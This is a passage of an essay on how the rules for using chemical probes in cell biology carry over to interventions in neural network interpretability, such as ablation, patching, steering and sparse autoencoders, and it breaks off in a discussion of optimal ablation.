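# Where the chemical probe analogy fails for neural network interpretability

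## Chemical probes, network interventions and the comparison between them

A chemical probe is a small molecule that biologists use to find out what a particular protein does. The molecule attaches to the protein and changes its activity, usually by blocking it, and the biologist observes the effect on the cell. If the cell stops dividing, the protein probably plays a part in cell division. Researchers who study artificial neural networks reason in much the same way. They change some of the numbers inside a trained network while it is running, then infer the role of those numbers from the change in the output. Interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, relies heavily on such experiments.

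Chemical probes and network interventions can both affect more than the researcher intended. A molecule that blocks two proteins, for example, produces a result that looks like evidence about one of them. Poorly selective molecules have misled biologists for decades, and chemists have responded with numerical criteria for probes and rules for using them. How many of those rules interpretability researchers should adopt depends on how closely a network resembles a cell.

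### What a chemical probe is for

*Systematic literature review reveals suboptimal use of chemical probes* (Sterling, Baker and colleagues, 2023) defines chemical probes as well-characterised small molecules that are potent and selective for a protein of interest. It distinguishes them from "drugs", which are used in the clinic, and from "inhibitors" and "ligands", which act on a protein but are not characterised well enough to count as probes. *Choose and Use Your Chemical Probe Wisely to Explore Cancer Biology* (Blagg and Workman, 2017) explains that a drug may treat patients better because it acts on several proteins, but this makes it a bad probe for an experiment about one protein.

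Biologists can also study a protein by getting rid of it. CRISPR edits the gene, and RNA interference destroys the messenger molecule from which the cell makes the protein. Both are slow and usually remove the whole protein, whereas a chemical probe acts quickly and can block one activity while leaving the protein in place. Blagg and Workman describe a case in which this difference settled which part of the protein SMARCA2 certain tumour cells needed to grow. SMARCA2 has a bromodomain, which attaches to chemical marks on the packaging of DNA, and an ATPase, which supplies energy. Removing all of SMARCA2 stopped the cells from growing, but a selective probe for the bromodomain did not. Growth returned when the cells received a SMARCA2 with a broken bromodomain, but not when they received one with an inactive ATPase, which showed that they needed the ATPase.

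All of this depends on an assumption about cause. When treatment with a probe changes a cell, biologists attribute the change to the protein that the probe targets, according to the Chemical Probes Portal, a free website where experts rate probes. They observe the change but only assume that this protein caused it. Blagg and Workman expect most small molecules to act on several proteins inside a cell, so the assumption is usually shaky. Sterling and colleagues cite a prediction that the median number of protein targets per molecule is as high as 329. An off-target effect is a change that an intervention causes by acting on something other than its intended target.

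The enzyme MTH1, for example, breaks down damaged building blocks of DNA before the cell can use them, as Workman (2017) explains in *Call to bioscientists*. Early studies reported that two MTH1 inhibitors, TH287 and TH588, killed cancer cells. Scientists at AstraZeneca then made more selective inhibitors, which reached MTH1 inside the cells, but the cells kept growing. TH287 also killed cancer cells that contained no MTH1. Later work traced the killing to tubulin, a protein cells use to build part of their internal scaffolding.

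According to Blagg and Workman, the original claim also drew on RNA interference, and the later group could reproduce that result with the same reagent. But other reagents aimed at MTH1 failed to confirm it, and so did CRISPR. The small molecule and the RNA interference reagent had given the same wrong answer, each apparently through its own off-target effect.

### The criteria and the rules of use

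The consensus criteria concern the molecule. Sterling and colleagues list them as potency below 100 nanomolar (nM) against the purified protein, at least 30-fold selectivity over related proteins of the same family, and activity on the target in cells at concentrations ideally below 1 micromolar (μM), or 1,000 nM. The European consortium EUbOPEN, which develops probes and gives them to other laboratories, sets nearly the same thresholds on its page *Chemical probes*, but accepts 10 μM in cells for proteins with only a shallow binding surface. These thresholds are conventions, and chemists relax them for difficult targets.

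A chemical probe's selectivity depends on its dose, so potency, selectivity and dose need to be considered together. In the simplest model of binding, a molecule at concentration C occupies a fraction C/(C + K) of a protein, where K is the concentration at which it occupies half. Take a probe that only just passes, with K at 100 nM for its target and 3,000 nM for the target's nearest relative. It occupies 50% of the target and 3% of the relative at 100 nM, 91% and 25% at 1 μM, and 99% and 77% at 10 μM. The last tenfold increase in dose raises occupancy of the target by 8 percentage points and of the relative by 52.

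The first rule of use is therefore to keep the concentration close to the one shown to affect the target. Blagg and Workman complain that many laboratories instead raise the dose until they see an effect, commonly cell death. They advise caution with any result in cancer cells above 10–20 μM.

Biologists also want evidence of target engagement, meaning that the probe reached its protein in the living cell and acted on it. GSK-J1 blocks the enzyme KDM6B in a test tube but carries a charged group that keeps it out of cells. Chemists masked the charge to make GSK-J4, which enters the cell and releases the active molecule there. KDM6B removes a particular chemical mark from the packaging of DNA, so the mark should increase when the enzyme is blocked. Blagg and Workman report that it increased in cells treated with GSK-J4 but not in cells treated with GSK-J1. A biologist who saw no effect from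 GSK-J1 therefore couldn't conclude anything about the enzyme from that result.

The remaining rules are about comparing the probe with other compounds. An inactive control is a near-copy of the probe that should no longer act on the target. If the probe changes the cell and the control does not, the target becomes a better explanation. If both change it in the same way, something else is probably responsible. Ideally the control keeps all the probe's off-targets, though in practice it may lose some. An orthogonal probe acts on the same target but has a different chemical structure, so it is unlikely to share the original probe's off-targets. An effect that both probes produce therefore probably comes from the shared target.

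Blagg and Workman reserve the term "gold standard" for a more demanding test, in which researchers mutate the target so that the probe can no longer bind and then check whether the effect disappears. Deleting the target serves a similar purpose. OTS167, a clinical candidate that was thought to fight cancer by inhibiting the protein MELK, worked just as well on cells from which researchers had deleted MELK.

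### LY294002

The molecule LY294002 fails most of these tests, yet laboratories have used it for three decades. Its discoverers described it in 1994 as an inhibitor of PI3 kinase (PI3K), a family of enzymes that carry signals for cell growth and survival, when biologists had nothing better. Workman calls it a "pathfinder probe", an early molecule that opens up a subject and should then be replaced by its successors. Blagg and Workman put its binding constant for PI3K at 1.6 μM, sixteen times the present limit. Because it binds weakly, users need high doses. By the formula above, occupying 90% of the PI3K takes about 14 μM, which is already in the range where Blagg and Workman advise caution.

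Researchers found its other targets gradually. The Chemical Probes Portal's *LY294002* page cites *Exploring the specificity of the PI3K family inhibitor LY294002* (Gharbi, Zvelebil and colleagues, 2007) for the finding that the molecule binds both kinases related to PI3K and proteins with no apparent relation to it. *The commonly used PI3-kinase probe LY294002 is an inhibitor of BET bromodomains* (Dittmann, Werner and colleagues, 2014) identified BRD2, BRD3 and BRD4 as three of the unrelated proteins. These are BET proteins, which attach to marks on the packaging of DNA and help switch genes on, and they are structurally unrelated to PI3K. The 30-fold criterion requires a selectivity test only within the target's own family, and such a test would have missed them.

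Dittmann and colleagues also profiled LY303511, a close analogue of LY294002 that does not act on PI3K and so looks like a natural inactive control. It inhibited the same three BET proteins, and it reduced inflammation and cell growth much as recently discovered BET inhibitors do. An effect that LY294002 shares with LY303511 is therefore not evidence about PI3K. Biologists had seen such shared effects but could not explain them. In *Studying epigenetic complexes and their inhibitors with the proteomics toolbox*, Weigt, Hopf and Médard (2016) consider the bromodomain proteins the most likely cause. The control was useful here because it kept the off-target activity, so anyone who ran it could have doubted the PI3K explanation before knowing the right one.

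Estimates of LY294002's use vary considerably. Weigt and colleagues cite more than 5,000 papers in PubMed that used it as a PI3K inhibitor, while Blagg and Workman cite 30,000 publications. Workman's Google Scholar search returned 1,190 publications for 2016 alone, although those papers did not necessarily misuse the molecule. The Portal now lists LY294002 as unsuitable as a chemical probe.

LY294002 is still used. *Novel Roles of the GPI-Anchor Cleaving Enzyme, GDE2*, a study of mice that lack a brain enzyme, used it to block PI3K in slices of hippocampus. The paper acknowledges that the molecule also inhibits the kinases CK2, PIM1, mTOR and PLK1. It rules out CK2 and PLK1 based on what they are known to modify, and mTOR because its signalling was undisturbed in the hippocampus of these mice. To address PIM1, the study measured phosphorylation of AKT, a protein that PIM1 does not modify,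 and found that LY294002 had lowered it. This is decent evidence that LY294002 engaged PI3K, but it cannot rule out a contribution from BRD4, because the molecule can block both at once.

The review *The mechanism of the PI3K-AKT-mTOR signaling pathway in renal cell carcinoma* describes an experiment in which kidney cancer cells received 20 μM of LY294002 for 24 hours. Several immune-related proteins increased, and the review attributes the increase to the loss of PI3K signalling. That may be right, but LY294002 also inhibits BET proteins, which help to control the gene expression that the experiment measured. This off-target activity is hard to dismiss at 20 μM.

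### How laboratories use good probes

LY294002 is an old, poor molecule, and better ones might have solved the problem. Sterling and colleagues tested this with eight probes that the Portal's reviewers had rated three or four stars out of four. They screened 1,131 articles that mentioned the probes and kept the 662 research papers whose experiments used one of them on cells. For each paper, they checked whether the researchers had kept the concentration within the recommended range, and whether they had used the matched inactive control and an orthogonal inhibitor where each existed.

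| Probe | Target | Papers | Dose too high | No inactive control | No orthogonal inhibitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC1999 | EZH2 | 49 | 35% | 88% | 53% |
| UNC0638 | G9a/GLP | 54 | 70% | 98% | 57% |
| GSK-J4 | KDM6 | 153 | 12% | 89% | none available |
| A-485 | CBP/p300 | 30 | 47% | 90% | 60% |
| AMG900 | Aurora kinases | 21 | 14% | none available | 52% |
| AZD1152 | Aurora kinases | 128 | 31% | none available | 61% |
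| AZD2014 | mTOR | 93 | 14% | none available | 40% |
| THZ1 | CDK7 | 134 | 2% | 93% | 69% |
| All eligible papers | | 662 | 22% | 92% | 58% |

Controls were a bigger problem than dose overall, though the dose problem varied enormously between probes. Only one of the 54 papers on UNC0638 included its inactive control. Four of the eight probes have both an inactive control and orthogonal alternatives, and 267 papers used one of those four. Only 11 of those papers, or 4%, followed all three rules. The 4% that people quote from the review is a share of these 267 papers, not of the full 662.

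The reviewers were lenient in places. They did not count a paper as a violation if it exceeded the recommended dose in only some experiments, and for THZ1 they accepted any other inhibitor of the same broad kinase family as orthogonal. They also acknowledge that they may have underestimated good practice, since their searches may have missed well-designed studies and some authors may have had good reasons for using a higher dose. The recommended dose is itself a matter of judgement. For UNC1999, the maximum is 400 nM on one expert website and 3 μM on another; 10% of the papers kept to the lower limit and 37% to the higher.

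The review counted missing checks but did not establish how many of the 662 papers had reached a wrong conclusion, and some of the unchecked conclusions are surely correct. Sterling and colleagues call the papers "unfinished projects", which seems fair. Other scientists build on them anyway. Papers that had omitted an available inactive control accounted for 83% of the relevant citations.

As a remedy, they propose a "rule of two": every study should use at least two compounds at recommended concentrations, either two orthogonal probes or one probe with its inactive control. Studies should include both kinds of comparison when both are available. They also want every manuscript to give evidence of target engagement. They estimate the extra work at a few more wells on a plate and one or two more lanes on a gel.

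A shortage of tools is sometimes the obstacle. In *The Chemical Probes Portal*, Sanfelice, Antolin and colleagues (2024) count 803 probes on the site and 332 compounds with a suitable inactive control. For more than half of the probes, then, a biologist has no matched control and can meet the rule only with a second, orthogonal probe, if one exists. They list a further 258 compounds as unsuitable and report that researchers still commonly use low-quality ones.

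### Interventions on a neural network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's numbers and from weights set during training. In a language model, each word or word fragment of the input has its own list at every layer, often thousands of numbers long. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

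A feature is a property that the network represents internally, for example that a sentence is about France or that a piece of code contains an error. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in activation space, where activations that extend further along the direction indicate a stronger presence of the feature. When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions overlap. This is called superposition.

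Suppose a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". A researcher could intervene on the model in several ways to learn how it does this.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, and its closest equivalent in biology is deleting a gene. The researcher takes a component, such as an attention head (a small unit that moves information from one position in the text to another), and replaces its activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on an unrelated input. The rest of the network runs as usual. If the probability of "Paris" falls sharply, the head seems to have contributed to the answer.

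Activation patching copies an activation, or part of one, from one run into another. The researcher runs the sentence about Italy, saves the activations at the word "Italy" in some middle layer, and inserts them at the word "France" while the model processes the other sentence. If the model now answers "Rome", the copied activations contained enough information about the country to determine the answer. Repeating this at other layers and positions shows roughly where the information travels.

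Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations h, so the network continues with h + αv, where the number α sets the strength. One common way to obtain v is to average the activations over many French sentences and subtract their average over the same sentences in English. The model may then answer in French at a suitable α but produce nonsense at a very large one, so α is somewhat like a dose.

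A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies directions without asking the researcher to name the property beforehand. It is a second, smaller model, trained to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is the amount of that direction present. For any one input, nearly all the f's are zero. The researcher looks at the texts on which a given f is large, sees, for example, that they all concern France, and labels the direction "France". The researcher can then intervene on the supposed France feature by setting that f to zero or raising it.

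That label deserves the same suspicion as the words "PI3K inhibitor" on a vial, because it records what somebody believes the direction represents. If turning the direction down makes the model stop identifying Paris as a capital, the researcher will be inclined to attribute this to the France feature, but the experiment alone does not rule out that the direction also carried information about cities or about capitals in general.

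### Two meanings of "probe"

The word "probe" can cause confusion because in interpretability it usually means a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. For example, they might collect the activations for ten thousand sentences, half in the past tense and half in the present, and train the classifier to tell the two apart. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about tense. This does not show that the network uses that information, because the linear probe only reads the activations and does not change the network's output.

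A chemical probe changes the thing it acts on. The comparable interventions in a neural network are ablation, patching, steering and edits to SAE directions. A linear probe is closer to a stain that makes one kind of molecule visible under a microscope. But if a researcher steers with the direction a linear probe has learned, the questions about dose and off-target effects apply.

The term "orthogonal" needs similar care. In mathematics it describes directions at right angles, but an orthogonal chemical probe is a second probe with a different structure from the first. Its counterpart in a network may well point in nearly the same direction as the original.

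### Rules and counterparts

The checks on a chemical probe each have a rough equivalent for an intervention on a network.

| Rule for a chemical probe | Nearest counterpart in a network |
|---|---|
| Potency: the molecule acts on its target at a low concentration | A small change to the activations, relative to their usual size, is enough to alter the behaviour in question |
| Selectivity: it acts far more weakly on other proteins | Other features and unrelated behaviours stay much as they were |
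| Target engagement: it reached the protein in the cell and acted on it | The intended feature or component took the intended value, and the computation that depends on it changed accordingly |
| Limited dose: the concentration stays near the validated one | The strength of the intervention keeps activations within the range that ordinary inputs produce |
| Inactive control: a near-copy that should not act on the target | A random direction of the same length, or a patch from an input that differs in everything except the property under study |
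| Orthogonal probe: a different structure aimed at the same target | A direction for the same feature that a different method has found, such as an SAE direction beside a difference of averages |

Potency is the weakest match among these pairs, because a researcher can make a change to a network as large as she likes without having to get a substance into a cell. The test on cells that lack the target has a closer equivalent, in which the researcher ablates the component thought to produce the effect, applies the intervention again, and checks whether the effect persists.

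The fit also depends on five differences between a network and a cell.

1. A researcher who has a network's weights can read and set every activation in it, while a biologist measures only a fraction of what a cell contains.
2. Ablating a component takes a line or two of code and one more run, so a researcher can often do it for every component in turn, while deleting a protein takes laboratory work for each gene.
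3. A researcher can run the same network on the same input with and without the intervention and hold everything else fixed, while cultured cancer cells vary so much that, as Sterling and colleagues note, biologists often cannot repeat even their own experiments under the same conditions.
4. An intervention on a network writes numbers to a place that the researcher has specified, while a molecule has to find its protein among thousands of others and bind to it.
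5. Researchers can build or train a network whose mechanism they know in advance and try their methods on it, while nobody can build a living cell to a fully known design.

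## What full access to weights and activations settles

Biologists discovered the off-targets of LY294002 one at a time because they had no complete list of what the molecule bound to inside a cell. A researcher who has a network's weights can record every activation with and without an intervention, then subtract one set from the other to get a complete list of the activations that changed.

### The case for optimism

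In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah describes the advantages of full access. He compares networks with brains rather than drug targets, and admits that he knows little about neuroscience, but most of his points also apply to cells. A neuroscientist can record only some of the neurons in a brain, on a limited number of stimuli, and soon loses access to them because electrodes come out and animals die. Researchers studying a network can record every neuron on millions of inputs without noise, and can return to exactly the same neurons for more measurements.

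Having the weights is an even bigger advantage. A complete map of the connections in a brain would still leave out how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits. Researchers have all of this information for a neural network, and Olah thinks they can sometimes read an algorithm directly off the weights. He cites a project that rewrote a large part of a vision network from scratch and spliced the new part into the model. Different laboratories can also study the same network, so if one reports that a certain neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 detects cars, any other can check that same neuron.

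With the weights, researchers can also compute gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. One backward pass computes the gradients for every activation, so researchers can rank them all by likely influence before intervening on any.

Even critics of the field accept much of this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish, argues that interpretability has serious statistical problems. But it also describes the field as being in a "favorable position" compared with other sciences, because researchers have full access to the system, can intervene on it freely, and can build comparison networks that lack the mechanism in question. This remark is part of a proposal for working out which questions about a network have a single answer. The paper presents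 access as a means of working this out, and doesn't claim that it has already been worked out.

Developers have full access to the weights and activations of their own models, and anyone can have it for models with published weights, such as the Pythia language models. Someone who uses a closed model through a website sees its outputs but cannot record or change its activations, so outsiders who want to check claims about its internals depend on the developer.

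### More features than numbers

The complete list of changes in activations is harder to interpret than a biologist's list of off-target proteins. Each protein is a separate molecule, so a biologist who finds BRD4 on the list can look up what it does. A single activation often has no single function to look up, because superposition spreads each feature over several activations and each activation helps represent several features.

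Suppose a layer has two activations and represents three features, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer adds up the directions of whichever features are present. To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. It replaces any negative answer with zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced small networks of this kind, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes them as

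x = Wf and f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Here f holds the strengths of the features, the columns of W are their directions, x holds the activations and f′ holds the readings. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a constant, which is zero in the example.

| Features present at strength 1 | Activations | Reading for feature 1 | Reading for feature 2 | Reading for feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
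| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when only one feature is present, even though neither activation represents a single feature. When two are present, each appears at half its strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the layer's activations are the same as with no features.

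A network can tolerate these errors if its features rarely occur together. When features were common, the networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. As features became rarer, the networks stored four as two opposite pairs, and then five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a dot product of 0.31, so each feature produces a false reading of 0.31 for both its neighbours unless a negative bias b removes it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) calls any non-zero dot product between two feature directions interference. Positive interference does more harm because ReLU removes only negative interference.

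Superposition can cause off-target effects even when a researcher knows every number in the layer. Suppose only feature 2 is present and she steers towards feature 1 by adding d₁. The activations move from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0.5, 0.87), which halves the reading for feature 2. Ablating the first activation removes feature 1 completely, but it also lowers the reading for each of the other two from 1 to 0.75. She could predict both side effects if she knew the three directions, but the directions aren't labelled in the weights or the recorded activations.

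Researchers therefore have to estimate the directions using assumptions. SAEs are built on the assumption that only a few features are present at once, and the researcher chooses how many directions the dictionary contains. Even if researchers knew the directions, the activations alone might not show how strongly each feature is present. In the example, the activations (0.5, 0.87) fit features 1 and 2 at strength 1, but they fit strengths of 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5 for the three features equally well. The only reason to prefer the first answer is the assumption that few features are present. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites Leask and colleagues (2025) for the finding that learned features are not a unique way to divide up a network's activity, and concludes that the evidence leaves these features underdetermined as mechanisms.

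### Identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could in principle single out its value. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if the available evidence rules out every incompatible explanation. If it isn't identifiable, collecting more evidence of the same kind won't help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of non-identifiability.

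One is underspecification, where many descriptions fit the same observations. The feature strengths above are an example. Another would be a linear probe trained to recognise French sentences, all of which happen to contain accented letters. The probe would score equally well whether its direction tracked the language or the accents. Underspecification mainly affects methods that observe activations without changing them, including linear probes and SAEs. Researchers can reduce it by accepting only certain kinds of explanation, such as simple ones.

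The other cause is overdetermination, where several pathways in the network are each enough to produce the behaviour. This mainly affects methods that intervene. The paper illustrates it with a system whose input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either is 1.

A researcher is studying a system with two interchangeable components, A and B. She wants to find the circuit, meaning the part of the system that produces the behaviour. When she sets B to zero, A alone reproduces every output, and when she sets A to zero, B does too. Keeping both also works, so three circuits pass the test. Choosing the smallest rules out keeping both, but no general preference for simplicity can decide between A and B because they are interchangeable.

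A different intervention does break it. When X is 0, she sets A to 1, and the output becomes 1. If the circuit contained only B, the output would be 0. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the circuit that contains only A, leaving only the circuit with both components.

Full access helps a great deal because a researcher with the weights can run as many interventions as her computing budget allows. If some explanation fits exactly, more interventions can shrink the set of explanations that fit but cannot enlarge it. She still has to choose the right interventions, because in larger networks some redundant pathways matter only in certain contexts, or only after an ablation, as in self-repair. The paper acknowledges that finding interventions to separate these pathways is an open problem.

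### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how bad the problem is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They asked which logic gates the network uses to compute XOR and where those gates are.

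Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies that researchers also use on large models. In the first, they looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They listed every possible sub-network, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid labellings on average, for a total of 45,543.

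The second strategy starts with a hypothesized algorithm and looks for it in the network. If a group of neurons stores the result of an intermediate step, patching in their activations from another run should change the network's output just as changing that result would change the algorithm's answer. The share of patches that give the predicted output is called interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to match an algorithm's steps to groups of neurons with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

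Some of these explanations differ very little. For another network of the same size, the paper lists all 24 labellings of one circuit. Two of them differ only at the output neuron, which receives signals P and Q from the layer before. One labels this neuron "not P" and the other labels it "Q and not P". These gates give different outputs only when P and Q are both 0, which happens on none of the four XOR inputs. The count of 45,543 therefore includes explanations that agree about everything the network does in normal use. A researcher with full access could force P and Q to 0 and see which label fits, but she would be testing the network in a state that its inputs never produce.

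Other disagreements are more substantial, since the 85 circuits use different neurons and connections. The number of explanations also grew quickly with network size. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer and counted the explanations for each network, leaving out those for which they found none. The median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. Many of the counts are lower bounds, because the larger searches skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network.

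Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because it left less spare capacity, but the number did not fall significantly beyond four gates. A search of the last few layers of a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, found 3,209 valid circuits. The part searched contained only ten neurons, so this is weak evidence about large networks.

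### Fitting an algorithm to any network

Researchers can't exhaustively search a language model for where an algorithm's steps are stored, so the standard method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the locations instead. DAS learns an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, and assigns some of those coordinates to each step of the algorithm. The researcher swaps these coordinates between two runs, converts the result back into activations, and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the map so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

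DAS normally uses linear maps that rotate the coordinates, which assumes that features are directions. Some evidence suggests that networks also store information in non-linear ways. More flexible maps could capture this information, but they can also make the method meaningless. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

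The assumptions are not very demanding:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task.

The result holds roughly because the activations retain all the information about the input, so a flexible enough map can identify the input and choose activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. The map carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only turns the chosen activations into an answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, since the map needs perfect information about the network, which full access makes available.

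They also showed that training can find such maps in practice. One task gave Pythia models sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but flexible maps also aligned the algorithm with smaller models and even with models whose weights were random. In the largest model, an eight-layer map reached near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training, including before the model started to learn the task at around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely.

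Non-linear maps also obscured which layers held an algorithm's intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer network to take two pairs of inputs and decide whether both pairs matched or both differed. Linear maps found the algorithm's intermediate steps in the first two layers but did much worse in the third, which suggests that layer no longer stores them in an accessible form. Non-linear maps did almost perfectly in all three layers.

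In practice, though, the researchers could not fit one deliberately odd algorithm for the same task, which copied the first input and computed the rest in one step. It stayed near 50% with every kind of map, and they think their maps were too small to fit it. On the language task, a map trained on one set of names failed on sentences with new names. This is encouraging because it gives researchers a way to catch some bad alignments. A map that memorised particular sentences, rather than finding how the model handles names, should fail on names it has not seen.

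Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the features are linear. Otherwise, researchers have to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a principled way to do that. Their results make linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot formally justify this intuition.

### The realist's reply

A realist about mechanisms could reply that a network runs one particular computation, even if our tests can't distinguish it from others. The weights determine what happens on every input and after every intervention. On this view, Méloux and colleagues found that the tests were too weak, and Sutter and colleagues found that the maps were too flexible, but neither group showed that the network lacks a true mechanism.

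This is correct but incomplete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, without rejecting realism, that a realist still needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm. Full access guarantees only one description, the network's complete arithmetic, which is too long to explain anything. Researchers want a shorter description, which has to leave things out.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, if a network's answer is approximately a sum of contributions from its connections, circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. Suppose four components add 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the score for "Paris", and a total of 5 is enough to keep it ahead of every other answer. The components that add 4 and 1 form a sufficient circuit, and so do those that add 3 and 2, although the two circuits have no components in common. The number of possible combinations grows so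 quickly with the size of the network that such coincidences become unavoidable.

The realist has a good answer to this example too. The network uses all four components, and anyone with full access can learn what it does by measuring all four contributions. It is a mistake to ask for *the* small circuit when several would do. But researchers often ask for it, and Méloux and colleagues list several papers that describe finding "the circuit" for a behaviour.

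Early evidence is mixed on whether realistic models have as many alternatives as the toy networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neuron groups that researchers would normally report as explanations, in language models from three families. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that non-uniqueness seems to persist in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The problem therefore extends beyond toy networks, but its severity depends on the model and the input, so the enormous counts for XOR are a poor guide to how often a published circuit is wrong.

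Different circuits can also carry out the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes work by Bayat Makou and colleagues, who kept the task fixed, varied the input statistics, and found structurally different circuits for the same computation. A realist can easily accept this, because the algorithm may be unique even if its location in the network is not. That reply doesn't help much with XOR, where two different algorithms passed the same test.

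For some purposes the disagreement may not matter. Méloux and colleagues compare it to classical mechanics, which physicists can write in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian form, using different underlying quantities to predict the same experimental results. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a model's behaviour on familiar inputs can use any explanation that reliably allows this. But someone who wants to remove a dangerous mechanism has to know about every pathway that could produce it, because a sufficient circuit may be one of several.

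### Target engagement and selectivity

Full access relaxes the rule about target engagement more than any other. Biologists needed a separate measurement to show that GSK-J4 had reached its enzyme and blocked it. A researcher who sets an activation can read the value back and follow its effect through every later layer, so she needs no indirect assay to show that the intervention reached the intended location. She still needs evidence that this location holds the feature she wanted to change, which the recorded numbers alone cannot provide.

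The selectivity rule still applies. A change in an early layer usually alters most later activations at least slightly, so a complete list of changes doesn't show which ones are off-target effects. To decide that, the researcher has to know which features the changes belong to, and she can only estimate this. She also has to consider explanations she did not set out to test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit the evidence, instead of picking one.

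Full access makes mistakes easier to correct. When biologists learned that LY294002 also blocks BRD4, they could not go back to the cells used in thousands of old experiments to measure how much BRD4 had contributed. If somebody discovers that a direction thought to represent France also carries information about capital cities, anyone with the weights can repeat the original experiment on the same network and check how much of the result depended on the information about capitals.

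## Removing every component in turn

Each gene deletion takes laboratory work, so a biologist usually starts with the genes she already suspects. Ablation takes so little computation that a researcher can test every attention head in a model, including those she has no theory about. Chemical probes mislead when biologists credit an effect to the one protein they had in mind. A survey of every component can also mislead, even though the researcher doesn't choose one component in advance, because the results depend heavily on what she puts in a removed component's place and because a network can keep working without a component it normally uses.

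### What replaces a removed component

To ablate one head in the model that completes "The capital of France is", a researcher first runs the model normally and records the logit of each correct answer, the raw score the model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities. She then runs the model again, replacing the head's output with other numbers. The change in the logit is the head's measured effect.

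A researcher who removes a head has to insert something in place of its output, because the later layers do arithmetic on that output. Suppose the output is a single number, 6 for sentences about France and 4 for sentences about Italy. The next layer subtracts 5, and a positive result favours "Paris" while a negative one favours "Rome". If she inserts zero, the result is −5, so the model answers "Rome" for both countries and favours it five times as strongly as it would for a real sentence about Italy. If she inserts the average, 5, the result is 0 and favours neither city.

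Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes later layers treat the input as a different one or puts them in a state that no training input produced. Researchers measuring how much a component matters are interested in deletion, but almost any replacement also causes some spoofing.

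| Type of ablation | Replacement | What the researcher finds out | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Whether the model needs the component's output at all, including any part that never changes | Zero may be far from any normal value |
| Mean | The average over a set of inputs | Whether the model needs the part that varies within that set | The result depends on the set |
| Resample | The value from another input, drawn at random | The same, using a value that really occurs | Results are noisy, and the value carries information about the other input |
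| Counterfactual | The value from a matched input that lacks the relevant detail | Whether the component carries that detail | Somebody has to design the matched inputs |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | How well the model could do with no information from the component | The constant has to be trained |

Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation to keep spoofing to a minimum. The replacement is the constant a that minimises

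E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

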